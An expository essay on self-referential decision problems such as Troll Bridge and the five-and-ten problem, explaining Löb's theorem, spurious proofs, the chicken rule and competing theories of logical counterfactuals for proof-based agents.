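# Does a Theory of Counterfactuals Solve Self-Referential Decision Problems?

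## Decisions by an agent that can reason about itself

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. An agent that wants to cross a river can either wade, which is safe but a poor route, or use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll knows the agent's program and blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. A safe crossing is worth 10, wading 0, and the explosion −10. Several respectable agent designs refuse to use the bridge because they become certain that it would explode, even though an agent with sound logic seems free to cross. The forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, presents the problem as a counterexample to various theories of how an agent should reason about its options.

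The agent does not cross, so its error, if it is one, is about what would have happened if it had. One possible remedy is to give the agent a counterfactual method, which is a rule that assigns to every available action, including those the agent will never take, the utility to expect if the agent took it. (Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent.) In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski recalls that Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument that such a method would fix the agent's reasoning. Demski resisted this argument for a long time because he saw no real answer to the question of which counterfactuals are correct.

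### A supposition that is logically false

Much of decision theory treats the agent as separate from the problem it faces. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of a person playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and the player looks for the presses with the best result. He can reason about the whole game without thinking about himself because he is not part of it. An agent inside its environment has no such function. Its action is a fact about the environment, and it can draw conclusions about that fact as it can about any other. A decision is self-referential when evaluating it involves facts about the agent's own decision procedure.

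Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own source code. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that the program will select exactly one action, but to choose well it has to ask what would happen if it selected a different one. If it outputs "wade", then "this program outputs 'cross'" is impossible, like "7 is even", rather than merely false, as "it is raining" might be. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from such an impossibility a counterpossible.

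Ordinary logic doesn't help an agent evaluate counterfactuals. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" means only "either A is false or B is true", so the conditional is true whenever A is false. If the agent doesn't cross, then "if I cross, I gain 10" and "if I cross, I lose 10" are both true.

Soares and Fallenstein give a small example in which this leads to a wrong answer. Three actions, High, Med and Low, have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. A reasoner has to name the best action open to a program that always outputs Low. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the program picks this action, the payoff is that", starting with the highest payoff. It can prove that the program does not pick Med, and therefore that *if* the program picks Med, the payoff is 3. If it considers Med before High, it reports Med as the best action, even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

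Using probabilities instead of proofs creates a different problem. The probability of B given A is P(B & A) / P(A). If an agent is certain it will not do A, then P(A) = 0 and the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. People often answer that no real agent is certain of its own behaviour, since hardware can fail. The fraction is then defined, but it can still mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines being insane and expects the other consequences of insanity, so it keeps going left. If that is its only reason for going left, something is wrong with the agent, even though its arithmetic is correct.

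This problem has an older physical counterpart. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then had you chosen differently, it seems that either a law would have failed or the universe would have started out differently. Neither is easy to accept. On his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses Dmitri Gallow's attempt to keep both the laws and the initial conditions in place, and remains unconvinced. The physical problem is somewhat milder because we can consistently imagine a universe with a different beginning, but not a fixed program with a different output.

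From outside the problem, it is easy to see that crossing the bridge with sound logic gets 10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can try different agents in its place. Making that separation is most of the work of solving the problem, and the agent itself cannot observe it. They still treat the question as meaningful. People easily choose the larger of two sums of money, so they must be doing something when they consider the smaller one, and the puzzle is to explain what they do.

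### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

We need to specify the system such an agent reasons in before we can work out exactly what it can conclude about itself. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole-number arithmetic. Statements and proofs can have code numbers, so PA can express claims about programs and about proofs, including proofs in PA. Here □X means "X is provable in PA" and ⊥ is a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent.

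Self-reference of this kind can be harmless. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev considers an offer in which an agent gets chocolate if it says "yes" and no chocolate if it says "no". The agent says "yes" if it can prove that saying "yes" leads to chocolate, and otherwise says "no". The descriptions of the agent and the offer refer to each other, but the diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, guarantees that two such sentences exist. The proof follows directly from the terms of the offer, so the agent says "yes" and gets the chocolate.

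The difficulties start with a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955:

**If PA proves "if X is provable, then X", then PA proves X.**

Peano arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X" only for those X that it can prove anyway, as Graham Priest explains in Inference (2021). This is surprising because, if the axioms of arithmetic are true, then anything provable is true, so the statement holds for every X.

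The proof has the shape of a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus, which Schwarz tells in his textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume S is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. That derivation, from the truth of S to Santa Claus, is exactly what S claims to be possible. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Logicians block this argument by restricting talk of truth. Löb's proof puts "provable" where the joke has "true", and there the argument is sound:

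1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S which PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then X".
2. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then X" is provable too. And whatever is provable is provably provable, so "S is provable" is itself provable. Putting these together, X is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □S → □X.
3. By assumption PA proves □X → X. Hence it proves □S → X.
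4. But □S → X is equivalent to S. So PA proves S, therefore also □S, and by step 3 it proves X.

Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. The program searches for a proof that the other copy cooperates. It cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Both copies cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. To see why, let X be "the copies cooperate". If X is provable, the searches find the proof and the copies cooperate. PA can therefore prove "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it also proves X. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem for bounded proofs to give the argument for programs that can only search proofs up to some length k. The argument holds for every k above a certain threshold.

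The proof exists because the program would act on it, which happens to help in this game. The same mechanism can mislead an agent that would reject an option if it found a proof that the option is bad, and "spurious" proofs of this kind cause the five-and-ten problem. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began, quotes an introduction by Patrick LaVictoire that makes the general point. He writes that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

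Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. It states that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose PA could prove "2+2=5 is not provable", an example from the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. It would then also prove "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5", since a conditional with a false first half is true. By Löb's theorem, it would prove 2+2=5. So a consistent PA cannot prove that 2+2=5 is unprovable, which it would have to do to prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom gives a larger theory that can prove PA consistent but cannot prove its own consistency.

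A troll who blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent has therefore picked a condition that the agent can never exclude by proof. The same gap turns up even in the chocolate offer if one reverses it, so that "no" wins the chocolate. Slepnev's agent keeps its old rule. In the new game "if I say 'yes', I get chocolate" is equivalent to "I don't say 'yes'", so the agent now says "yes" exactly when PA proves that it won't. If PA is consistent there is no such proof, since the agent would act on it and PA could verify that it had. So the agent says "no" and gets the chocolate, "as long as PA is consistent", as Slepnev adds in passing. The agent is in no position to remove that qualification. (Some designs adopt this contrary habit on purpose, for every action, under the name of the chicken rule.)

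*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that the standard logics of knowledge and belief are no safer than arithmetic. Once they contain sentences that refer to themselves, the usual assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to inconsistency through Löb's theorem. The paper builds two replacement logics that avoid this. Priest points to a more drastic option, systems of arithmetic that tolerate contradictions and in which Löb's proof fails. But these systems give up modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", which an agent would need to work out the consequences of its actions.

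### Learning that you act and supposing that you act

So far "what would happen if" has stood for several things at once. Two quantities need separate names. An agent's *conditional expectation* for an action is the utility it expects on learning that it takes the action:

E(U | a) = the sum, over possible utilities u, of u × P(U = u | a).

The agent's *counterfactual expectation*, C(U | a), is the utility it expects would result if it took action a, however it works that out. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest conditional expectation, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses the counterfactual expectation instead.

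The case that separates them is the smoking lesion. Imagine that smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion does, and the same lesion also inclines people to smoke. You would enjoy smoking. Should you? To have some made-up figures, let the pleasure be worth 10 and cancer cost 100, let everyone with the lesion get cancer and nobody else, and let 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have it. Then

- E(U | smoke) = 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70
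- E(U | abstain) = −0.2 × 100 = −20

and EDT abstains. But abstaining does nothing about the lesion. If q is the probability that you have it, smoking leaves you with 10 − 100q and abstaining with −100q, so smoking is better by 10 whatever q is. CDT smokes, and most people who hear the story side with it. A doctor who learns that a stranger smokes is right to fear for him. The stranger, deciding whether to smoke, seems wrong to borrow the doctor's reasoning. David Lewis called EDT's habit here "an irrational policy of managing the news".

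EDT can be defended on the grounds that an agent that knows itself well already notices its urge to smoke. That urge is evidence of a lesion, and once the agent has taken it into account, smoking is no further evidence. Ellery Eells argued that sufficient self-knowledge rescues EDT in most such cases. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) accept that it often helps, but construct a blackmail case in which it doesn't. *Troll Bridge* also treats the lesion as an unsatisfactory example, and proposes the bridge as "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden internal fault (a lesion or inconsistent logic) would lead to an action and also make the outcome bad.

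Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes EDT as essentially the view that an agent should reason about an action as it would about any new piece of information, by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows. This means conditioning on the action when reasoning with probabilities, or taking the action as an extra premise when reasoning with proofs. An agent that picks whichever action it can prove to have the highest utility is therefore related to EDT, even though it uses no probabilities.

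The name CDT has two uses. In the narrow sense, the counterfactuals follow physical causation only. The standard method, from Judea Pearl, uses a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It cuts the arrows leading into the node for the agent's action, sets that node to the action under consideration, and works out the effects along the remaining arrows. In the smoking lesion problem, this removes the arrow from lesion to smoking, so smoking no longer has any bearing on cancer. In the broad sense, which Demski uses, CDT is any decision theory whose counterfactual expectations may differ from its conditional ones, whether the counterfactuals come from physical causation, some notion of logical causation, or something else. Eisenstat offered Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in this broad sense, which is a much weaker claim than the narrow one and therefore easier to defend.

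### What a full theory has to supply

CDT in either sense is a rule for evaluating actions. It recommends smoking in the lesion case because the graph has no arrow from smoking to cancer. If the graph had that arrow and the effect were large enough, the same rule, correctly applied, would recommend abstaining. The good advice therefore depends on the graph, which the person describing the case supplies.

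So a theory must also account for the facts that its rule takes as input. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified on this ground. An accurate description of a machine contains transistors but no single item labelled "the agent's action", and nobody has a general procedure for identifying the action from the transistors. The transistors cannot always be ignored, because they matter to the choice if some actions take more computation than others and too much computation overheats the machine. In the bridge problem, the agent also has to know whether its crossing has any bearing on the consistency of its logic, and a graph of physical causes does not contain that information.

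Gallow makes the same distinction in defending CDT in *Decision and foreknowledge*. He argues that some of the supposed problems for CDT are genuine but belong to "our theories of subjunctive supposition", our accounts of what would be so if something else were. This is a fair defence of CDT, but it also means accepting that CDT yields no recommendation until someone supplies the suppositions.

The agent also needs *a reason to trust the answers*. Most of them concern actions it won't take, so experience does little to correct them. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the agent's counterfactuals wrongly imply that an action is bad, the agent will avoid that action and never get the feedback that would have exposed the mistake. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore calls for a learning theory, a guarantee that under stated conditions the agent's counterfactual expectations will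 come to reflect the true consequences of its actions. The model for this is probability theory, whose axioms allow people very different starting beliefs but constrain how those beliefs fit together.

It is easy to build an agent that passes Troll Bridge if the only requirement is a decision rule. The agent can choose the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, with those expectations set by hand to 10 for crossing and 0 for wading. It then crosses, and it reaches the other side safely if its logic is consistent. But if the expectation for crossing is set to −10, an agent with the same rule wades through the stream instead.

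## The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its environment, and it decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would yield. Demski and Garrabrant show that such an agent can end up taking the $5 because it has found a valid proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing. In slightly simplified form, the two programs are:

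```
A():                                   (the agent)
  search for a long time for proofs of
    "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    with x and y in {0, 5, 10}
  if a proof turns up with x > y:  return 5
  otherwise:                       return 10

U():                                   (the environment)
  if A() = 10:  return 10
  if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The two programs refer to each other, as the agent and the chocolate offer did. The agent seems safe at first, because it takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more, and the environment pays more for taking the $10.

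### How the agent proves that the $10 is worth nothing

Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable, and the search is long enough to reach the proof.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 > 0, it returns 5.
3. By the environment's code, U() = 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. Since the agent returns 5, "A() = 10" is false. A conditional with a false first half is true, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true as well.
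5. Both halves hold. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the two programs and elementary logic, so PA can carry them out. It therefore proves □P → P and, by Löb's theorem, P.
7. The agent finds the proof of P and takes the $5.

PA has proved nothing false. It also proves the expected statement, "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", directly from the environment's code. The two conditionals about the $10 are compatible because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take it, which is correct. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P *spurious*, meaning that it is valid but its conclusion, that an action has a bad result, holds only because the agent never takes that action. Searching longer makes the agent do worse, since an agent with a short search may miss the proof and take the $10 by default, while one with a long enough search always takes the $5.

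### Which feature of the search allows this

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". Their program returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it doesn't, and this difference decides the outcome. If we swap the two bills in the agent's code, the same argument leads it to prove that the $5 is worth nothing and to take the $10, which is the right choice for an equally bad reason. A more even-handed agent could act on the first proof it finds that either bill is better, but then its choice can depend on the order in which it searches the proofs.

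The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2 because the agent might not act on a proof of P even if one exists. It might first find a proof in favour of the $10 and stop. This doesn't affect the program above, because a proof in favour of the $10 never stops its search. The objection is correct for the even-handed agent, so the derivation needs a further premise in that case.

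Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies the premise that the agent must know enough about the order of its own search. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.) Without some such restriction, an agent could prove by the same argument both that it takes the $5 and that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

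The paper works this out for an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell the agent whether any given statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible utilities and stores the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility. Suppose its list for the $10 starts with 0 and its list for the $5 starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, PA would also prove every conditional about taking it, so the agent would store 0 for the $10 and take the $5. This implication is itself provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. Benson-Tilsen's general result implies that, ties aside, this agent takes the $5 exactly when the first entry for the $10 is below both 5 and the first entry for the $5.

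A programmer could create this problem by accident. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger and constructs an agent that has the problem. A separate program gives this agent a proof, and the agent checks that the proof is valid before acting on it. Checking validity does not protect the agent, because the separate program searches only for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one.

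Slepnev adds that the problem can arise even if nobody designs the search maliciously. Suppose the environment runs a long computation before it pays out the $10. An ordinary proof that the $10 is better has to follow that computation, but the spurious proof can skip it, since that proof concerns a branch the agent never enters. The spurious proof may then be much shorter, so an agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may find it first.

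Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* traces the problem to the comparison of actions. An agent that only wants at least $7 doesn't need to compare actions. It looks for a proof of "if A() = 10 then U() ≥ 7" and takes the $10 if it finds one. The first half of that conditional is then true, so the conditional cannot hold merely because its first half is false. The problem returns for an agent with a fallback option that it abandons only for something provably better. This agent has to prove what the fallback would yield, but if it abandons the fallback, any conditional about what taking the fallback yields is true because its first half is false. The program at the start of this section is such an agent, with the $10 as its fallback.

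### The logical "if" as a counterfactual

The agent uses "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" to judge what it would get by taking the $10. But this "if" is the *material implication* of ordinary logic. For the action the agent does take, a true conditional gives the actual utility, because its first half is true and so its second half must be too. For any other action, the first half is false, so the conditional is true whether the second half gives a utility of 0, 10 or a million. An agent that compares actions by such conditionals therefore compares the real consequence of one action with an arbitrary number for another.

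Requiring the agent's beliefs to be true doesn't help. In an example from a comment on Slepnev's post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), an environment pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent relies on a module that gives 99% probability to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and to "if I take action 2, I get 5". It takes action 2, and both statements turn out true. If we scored the module by how much probability it gave to false statements, it would do very well.

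Switching to the "would" of ordinary speech does not help the agent on the orthodox account of such conditionals. As Williamson explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, that account makes all of them true when the first half is impossible. Whales are mammals by nature, so the account makes both "if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is" true. A program that returns 5 cannot return 10, so the orthodox "would" again allows every answer.

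Slepnev calls the misleading conditionals "silly" and the useful ones "serious", and concedes that he cannot say exactly what separates them. A reader of his *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) suggested calling a conditional silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its first half or proving its second half outright. Slepnev replied that one can tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so the criterion would depend on details that have nothing to do with the decision. The same reader also suggested calling a conditional serious if it can be proved without knowing anything about the agent. This works for the two bills, because "If A() = 10 then U() = 10" follows from the environment's code alone, while proving the spurious conditional requires the agent's code.

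### Replacing the agent with a constant

This second criterion suggests a way to avoid proofs. The agent can take the environment's code, replace every call to A() with a constant, and run the result once for each action. With 5 in place of A(), the environment returns 5, and with 10 it returns 10, so the agent takes the $10. It never has to prove anything about its own choice, because its own code no longer appears in the calculation. When a commenter on the "could" post asked what proof search adds to this method, Slepnev answered "Admittedly, not much", with an exception for environments that call another program that provably returns the same value as the agent.

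That exception matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Suppose the opponent runs a program B() that always returns the same answer as A() but is written in another programming language. The agent replaces the calls to A() and leaves B() alone:

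| Constant in place of A() | Payoff if B() cooperates | Payoff if B() defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is better by 1 in both columns, so the agent defects. B() does the same, and each player gets 1. But two of the four entries are impossible, since A() and B() cannot differ. If PA can prove that they always agree, a proof-based agent can derive "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 1", so it cooperates. Many decision theorists defend defection even against an exact copy, because neither player's action causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein reject this view and judge that the substitution method gives the wrong answer.

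The environment doesn't have to contain the agent's code. A comment on the "could" post describes an environment that calls only programs equivalent to the agent. Replacing A() then changes nothing, so every action gets the same score, even though the result depends entirely on what the agent decides.

The agent could replace the copies too, but it would first have to find them. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for every program whether it behaves the same as a given one. One can still prove that two programs agree in many particular cases, as noted in the discussion of *Initial thoughts on dissolving couldness*. A proof-based agent can use those cases without first listing the places where it occurs. Benson-Tilsen therefore keeps the riskier conditionals about A() itself, while acknowledging that a version closer to substitution would evaluate the two bills correctly.

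### The chicken rule

To keep searching for proofs, the agent needs some protection against spurious ones. Slepnev's "could" post, which builds on ideas of Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, already provides partial protection. The post asks in what sense a deterministic program "could" do something that it won't do. Its agent collects proofs, up to a fixed length, that show what utility follows from each action, then takes the action with the highest utility found. The actions it "could" take are the ones that appear in these proofs.

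Suppose PA had a short proof that this agent doesn't take the $10. Then PA would also prove that taking the $10 yields a million, and the agent would take it. A proof that this agent won't take an action therefore leads it to take that action, whereas such a proof led the agent at the start of this section to avoid the action. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar argument for an agent that checks possible outcomes from best to worst. Their procedure misjudges the program that always outputs Low, but it gets the best provable outcome when it evaluates its own choice. The agent cannot use this argument in its own reasoning, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent.

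The limit on proof length remained a weakness. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev calls it a "magic constant", since nothing in the environment determines what it should be. Without a limit, an agent that stops early might act on a silly conditional before finding the serious one. Slepnev's new agent uses an oracle in place of the limit and begins with an additional rule:

1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action at once.
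2. Otherwise, find for each action a utility that PA proves to follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The first step is the chicken rule. In a comment on the post, Nesov says that by April 2011 he had worked it out as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He published his own account the following March in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012). The name comes from "playing chicken with the universe", in which the agent threatens to falsify any proof that it won't take a particular action.

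In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves from the environment's code that taking the $10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent's first step would then make it take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it doesn't prove that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent finds 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10, and takes the $10. The Löbian argument fails at step 2, because a proof of P no longer leads the agent to take the $5.

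The rule prevents the agent from proving silly conditionals by ensuring that it cannot prove what it will choose, but it gives no criterion for which conditionals are serious. Someone who assumes that PA is sound can predict that the agent will take the $10, but PA cannot prove this. If PA did, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $5, and the rule would then make the agent take the $5.

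Benson-Tilsen finds this drawback unattractive, since the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and says it is unclear whether an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule. But Benson-Tilsen proves that the drawback is hard to avoid. An agent that works through lists of utilities can get the effect of the chicken rule by putting the highest possible utility first in every list. If the agent knows only which actions and outcomes are possible, this is the only order that guarantees the best action.

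The rule also covers only what the agent can prove. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. A brain scan could then reveal that the agent will take the $5. If the agent saw the scan, it would have strong evidence about its choice but no proof in PA, so the rule would not apply.

For agents that use probabilities, the direct analogue of the rule is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats random exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries each action, as the counterpart of the rule.

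The protection also depends on PA being sound. If PA did prove that the agent avoids some disastrous action, the rule would make the agent take it. This hardly matters in the five-and-ten problem, because the payoffs don't depend on whether PA is sound. In Troll Bridge, the payoff for crossing depends on the agent's logic, and the chicken rule fails.

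## Troll Bridge for an agent that acts on proofs

In the exact version of Troll Bridge, the only bad reason for crossing is an inconsistent logic. The agent reasons in PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA proves a contradiction. Demski published Eisenstat's results in 2019 as *Troll Bridge* because the original post was a bare piece of mathematics that was hard to follow and hard to find. (He thinks, without being sure, that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen added the story of the bridge and the troll.) With "stay" for wading through the stream, the two programs are:

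```
U():                                       (the environment)
  if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent:   return -10
  if A() = cross:                          return +10
  otherwise:                               return 0

A():                                       (the agent)
  1. if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = +10":   cross
  2. if PA proves "if A() = stay then U() = +10":    stay
  3. if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 0":     cross
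  4. if PA proves "if A() = stay then U() = 0":      stay
  5. otherwise:                                      stay
```

The agent needs a halting oracle to determine what PA proves. It is better protected than the agent that took the $5, because line 1 has the effect of the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent stays, it would also prove the conditional in line 1, and the agent would cross.

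### Why the agent becomes certain of an explosion

Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". The following steps use only the two programs and facts about provability, so PA can carry them out.

1. Suppose that L is provable: □L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Only lines 1 and 3 lead to crossing. So PA proves either that crossing yields +10 or that crossing yields 0.
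4. By step 1, PA also proves that crossing yields −10. Crossing can't yield two different utilities, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross: □(not cross).
5. Then PA also proves "if cross, then +10", because the first half is false. Whatever is provable is provably provable, so □□(cross → +10).
6. By line 1, a proof of "if cross, then +10" makes the agent cross. PA can read this off the agent's code, so step 5 gives □(cross).
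7. By steps 4 and 6, PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. So PA is inconsistent: □⊥.
8. The agent has crossed and PA is inconsistent, so the troll acts and U = −10.

Discharging both assumptions leaves "if □L, then crossing yields −10", which is □L → L. PA proves this conditional without any assumptions, so by Löb's theorem it proves L.

If PA is consistent, it has no proof that crossing yields +10 or 0. Such a proof would combine with L to give □(not cross), and steps 5 to 7 would then produce a contradiction. So lines 1 and 3 don't apply, and the remaining lines all make the agent stay. The agent gets 0 and is certain that crossing would have yielded −10.

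The original text concludes directly from step 3 that PA is inconsistent, on the ground that 0 = −10 or +10 = −10. This skips some steps, because two conflicting conditionals about crossing contradict each other only if the agent crosses, and at that point PA hasn't proved that it does. A reader of *Troll Bridge* supplied the missing steps, 5 and 6. Another reader gave a shorter argument. A consistent PA cannot prove that this agent won't cross, but in step 4 it has. A third reader asked how anyone can draw conclusions from the agent's source code, given that no procedure decides what every program does. Many particular programs are easy to analyse, though, and here we only need to assume the output and work out which lines could have produced it.

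The chicken rule fails here because the argument contains no proof that the agent stays. In the five-and-ten problem, the rule worked by making it unprovable that the agent doesn't take the $10. The Troll Bridge argument assumes that the agent crosses, then uses the rule (in steps 5 and 6) to show that its logic is inconsistent, which is what the troll punishes. Demski calls this a catch-22. Without the rule, the agent is vulnerable to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than this one, but with the rule it is vulnerable to this one.

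### How much depends on the agent's code

Stuart Armstrong objected that the result depends on the agent's default action. If line 5 told the agent to cross, then crossing would no longer show that PA had proved something good about crossing, and step 3 would fail. The same would happen if another line let the agent cross on a proof of −10.

Demski gave two answers. First, if an agent reasons sensibly only under some settings of its default, its designer needs a way to choose the right setting in advance, and Demski doubts that there is one. Second, the troll's rule can change with the agent's default. If the default is to cross, the troll can blow up the bridge when PA is inconsistent *or* when the agent reaches its default line. Demski had not checked the proof for this variant in detail, but it works. An agent that crosses by line 1 or line 3 has an inconsistent logic, as before, and one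 that crosses by default meets the new condition. Demski admits that he can then no longer accuse the agent of reasoning as if it controlled the consistency of PA, but he can still object that it rejects an action because taking it would be a sign of its own insanity.

For the program above, the default makes no difference. PA proves from the environment's code that staying yields 0, so a search that reaches line 4 always stops there. Armstrong then described a more general search, which runs through all possible utilities from highest to lowest, and remarked that its default is irrelevant. He thought the Löbian proof failed for this agent, but withdrew the point after Demski went through the proof again.

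The order in which the search tries the two actions decides whether this agent gets 10 or 0, though both of them took it to be unimportant. Step 6 needs line 1 to come before line 2. Suppose the agent instead tries staying first at each utility. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so an agent with an inconsistent logic would now stay. PA can prove this, so it can prove that if the agent crosses, then PA is consistent and crossing yields +10. The agent finds this proof and crosses safely. If PA is consistent, the earlier line about staying doesn't stop it, because a proof that staying yields +10 would give a proof that the agent crosses, and from that PA would prove its own consistency.

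This agent also fails against a different troll, which blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses even though PA proves that it won't. Steps 1 to 4 are then enough. They show that if the agent crosses, □(not cross) holds, so the troll blows up the bridge, and Löb's theorem again yields L. As long as PA proves only truths, the agent doesn't cross, whichever action it tries first.

The problem can seem unfair if the troll may be redesigned for every agent, since for any behaviour, some troll will punish it. Demski accepts that the troll is tailored, but proposes that supporters of the decision theory under attack should themselves agree that the agent's reason for crossing looks bad. Someone who thinks agents should evaluate actions by proofs would agree that inconsistency is a bad reason to cross. But someone who rejects provable consequences as a guide to action wouldn't accept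 a troll that punished every crossing PA proves to be bad, because using that troll would assume the point in dispute.

Armstrong's other objection concerned the logic of the original proof, which assumes that the agent crosses and applies Löb's theorem while that assumption is still in force. This treats the following as a valid pattern, with A for "the agent crosses":

from A → (□B → B), infer A → B.

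The inference isn't valid. Let A be the statement □B → B. The premise is then trivially true for any B, so PA would prove (□B → B) → B for every B. If B is a contradiction, that formula is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency.

The derivation above avoids this because, before using Löb's theorem, it drops the assumption that the agent crosses. Dropping the assumption doesn't weaken the argument, because "If the agent crosses, then □L implies U = −10" is equivalent to "□L implies that if the agent crosses, then U = −10", and the second form is exactly □L → L. Armstrong also noted that the inference would be valid if "provable" inside the assumption meant provable with A as an extra axiom.

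### Length of proof as a test of counterfactuals

Eisenstat built the problem to refute a proposal about which conditionals an agent should take seriously. In the five-and-ten problem, the sensible conditional about the $10 has a much shorter proof than the spurious one, which needs Löb's theorem. At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that, in general, if the shortest proof of "if A, then B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not B", then B would really happen if A were true. The participants called this "the Trolljecture" because most of them expected it to be false but could not at first find a counterexample. The test usually gives no answer when PA can quickly refute A, because both conditionals then have short proofs.

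*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives Eisenstat's case, with different payoffs and no troll. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

Eisenstat's proof uses Gödel's second theorem in place of Löb's. Let T be PA plus the axiom that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. We reason in T. Since the payoff isn't 0, PA is consistent. Since the agent took action 1, its search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA also proves that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent takes action 1. PA therefore proves the added axiom, so T is consistent if PA is. This means T proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So the added axiom contradicts PA, and PA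 proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

PA has no proof of the opposite, because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency, in which case the agent would take action 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Eisenstat expects that the agent would get 10 and PA would be consistent. He adds that even someone less sure of this should be surprised if a theory of counterfactuals gave the less intuitive answer with certainty.

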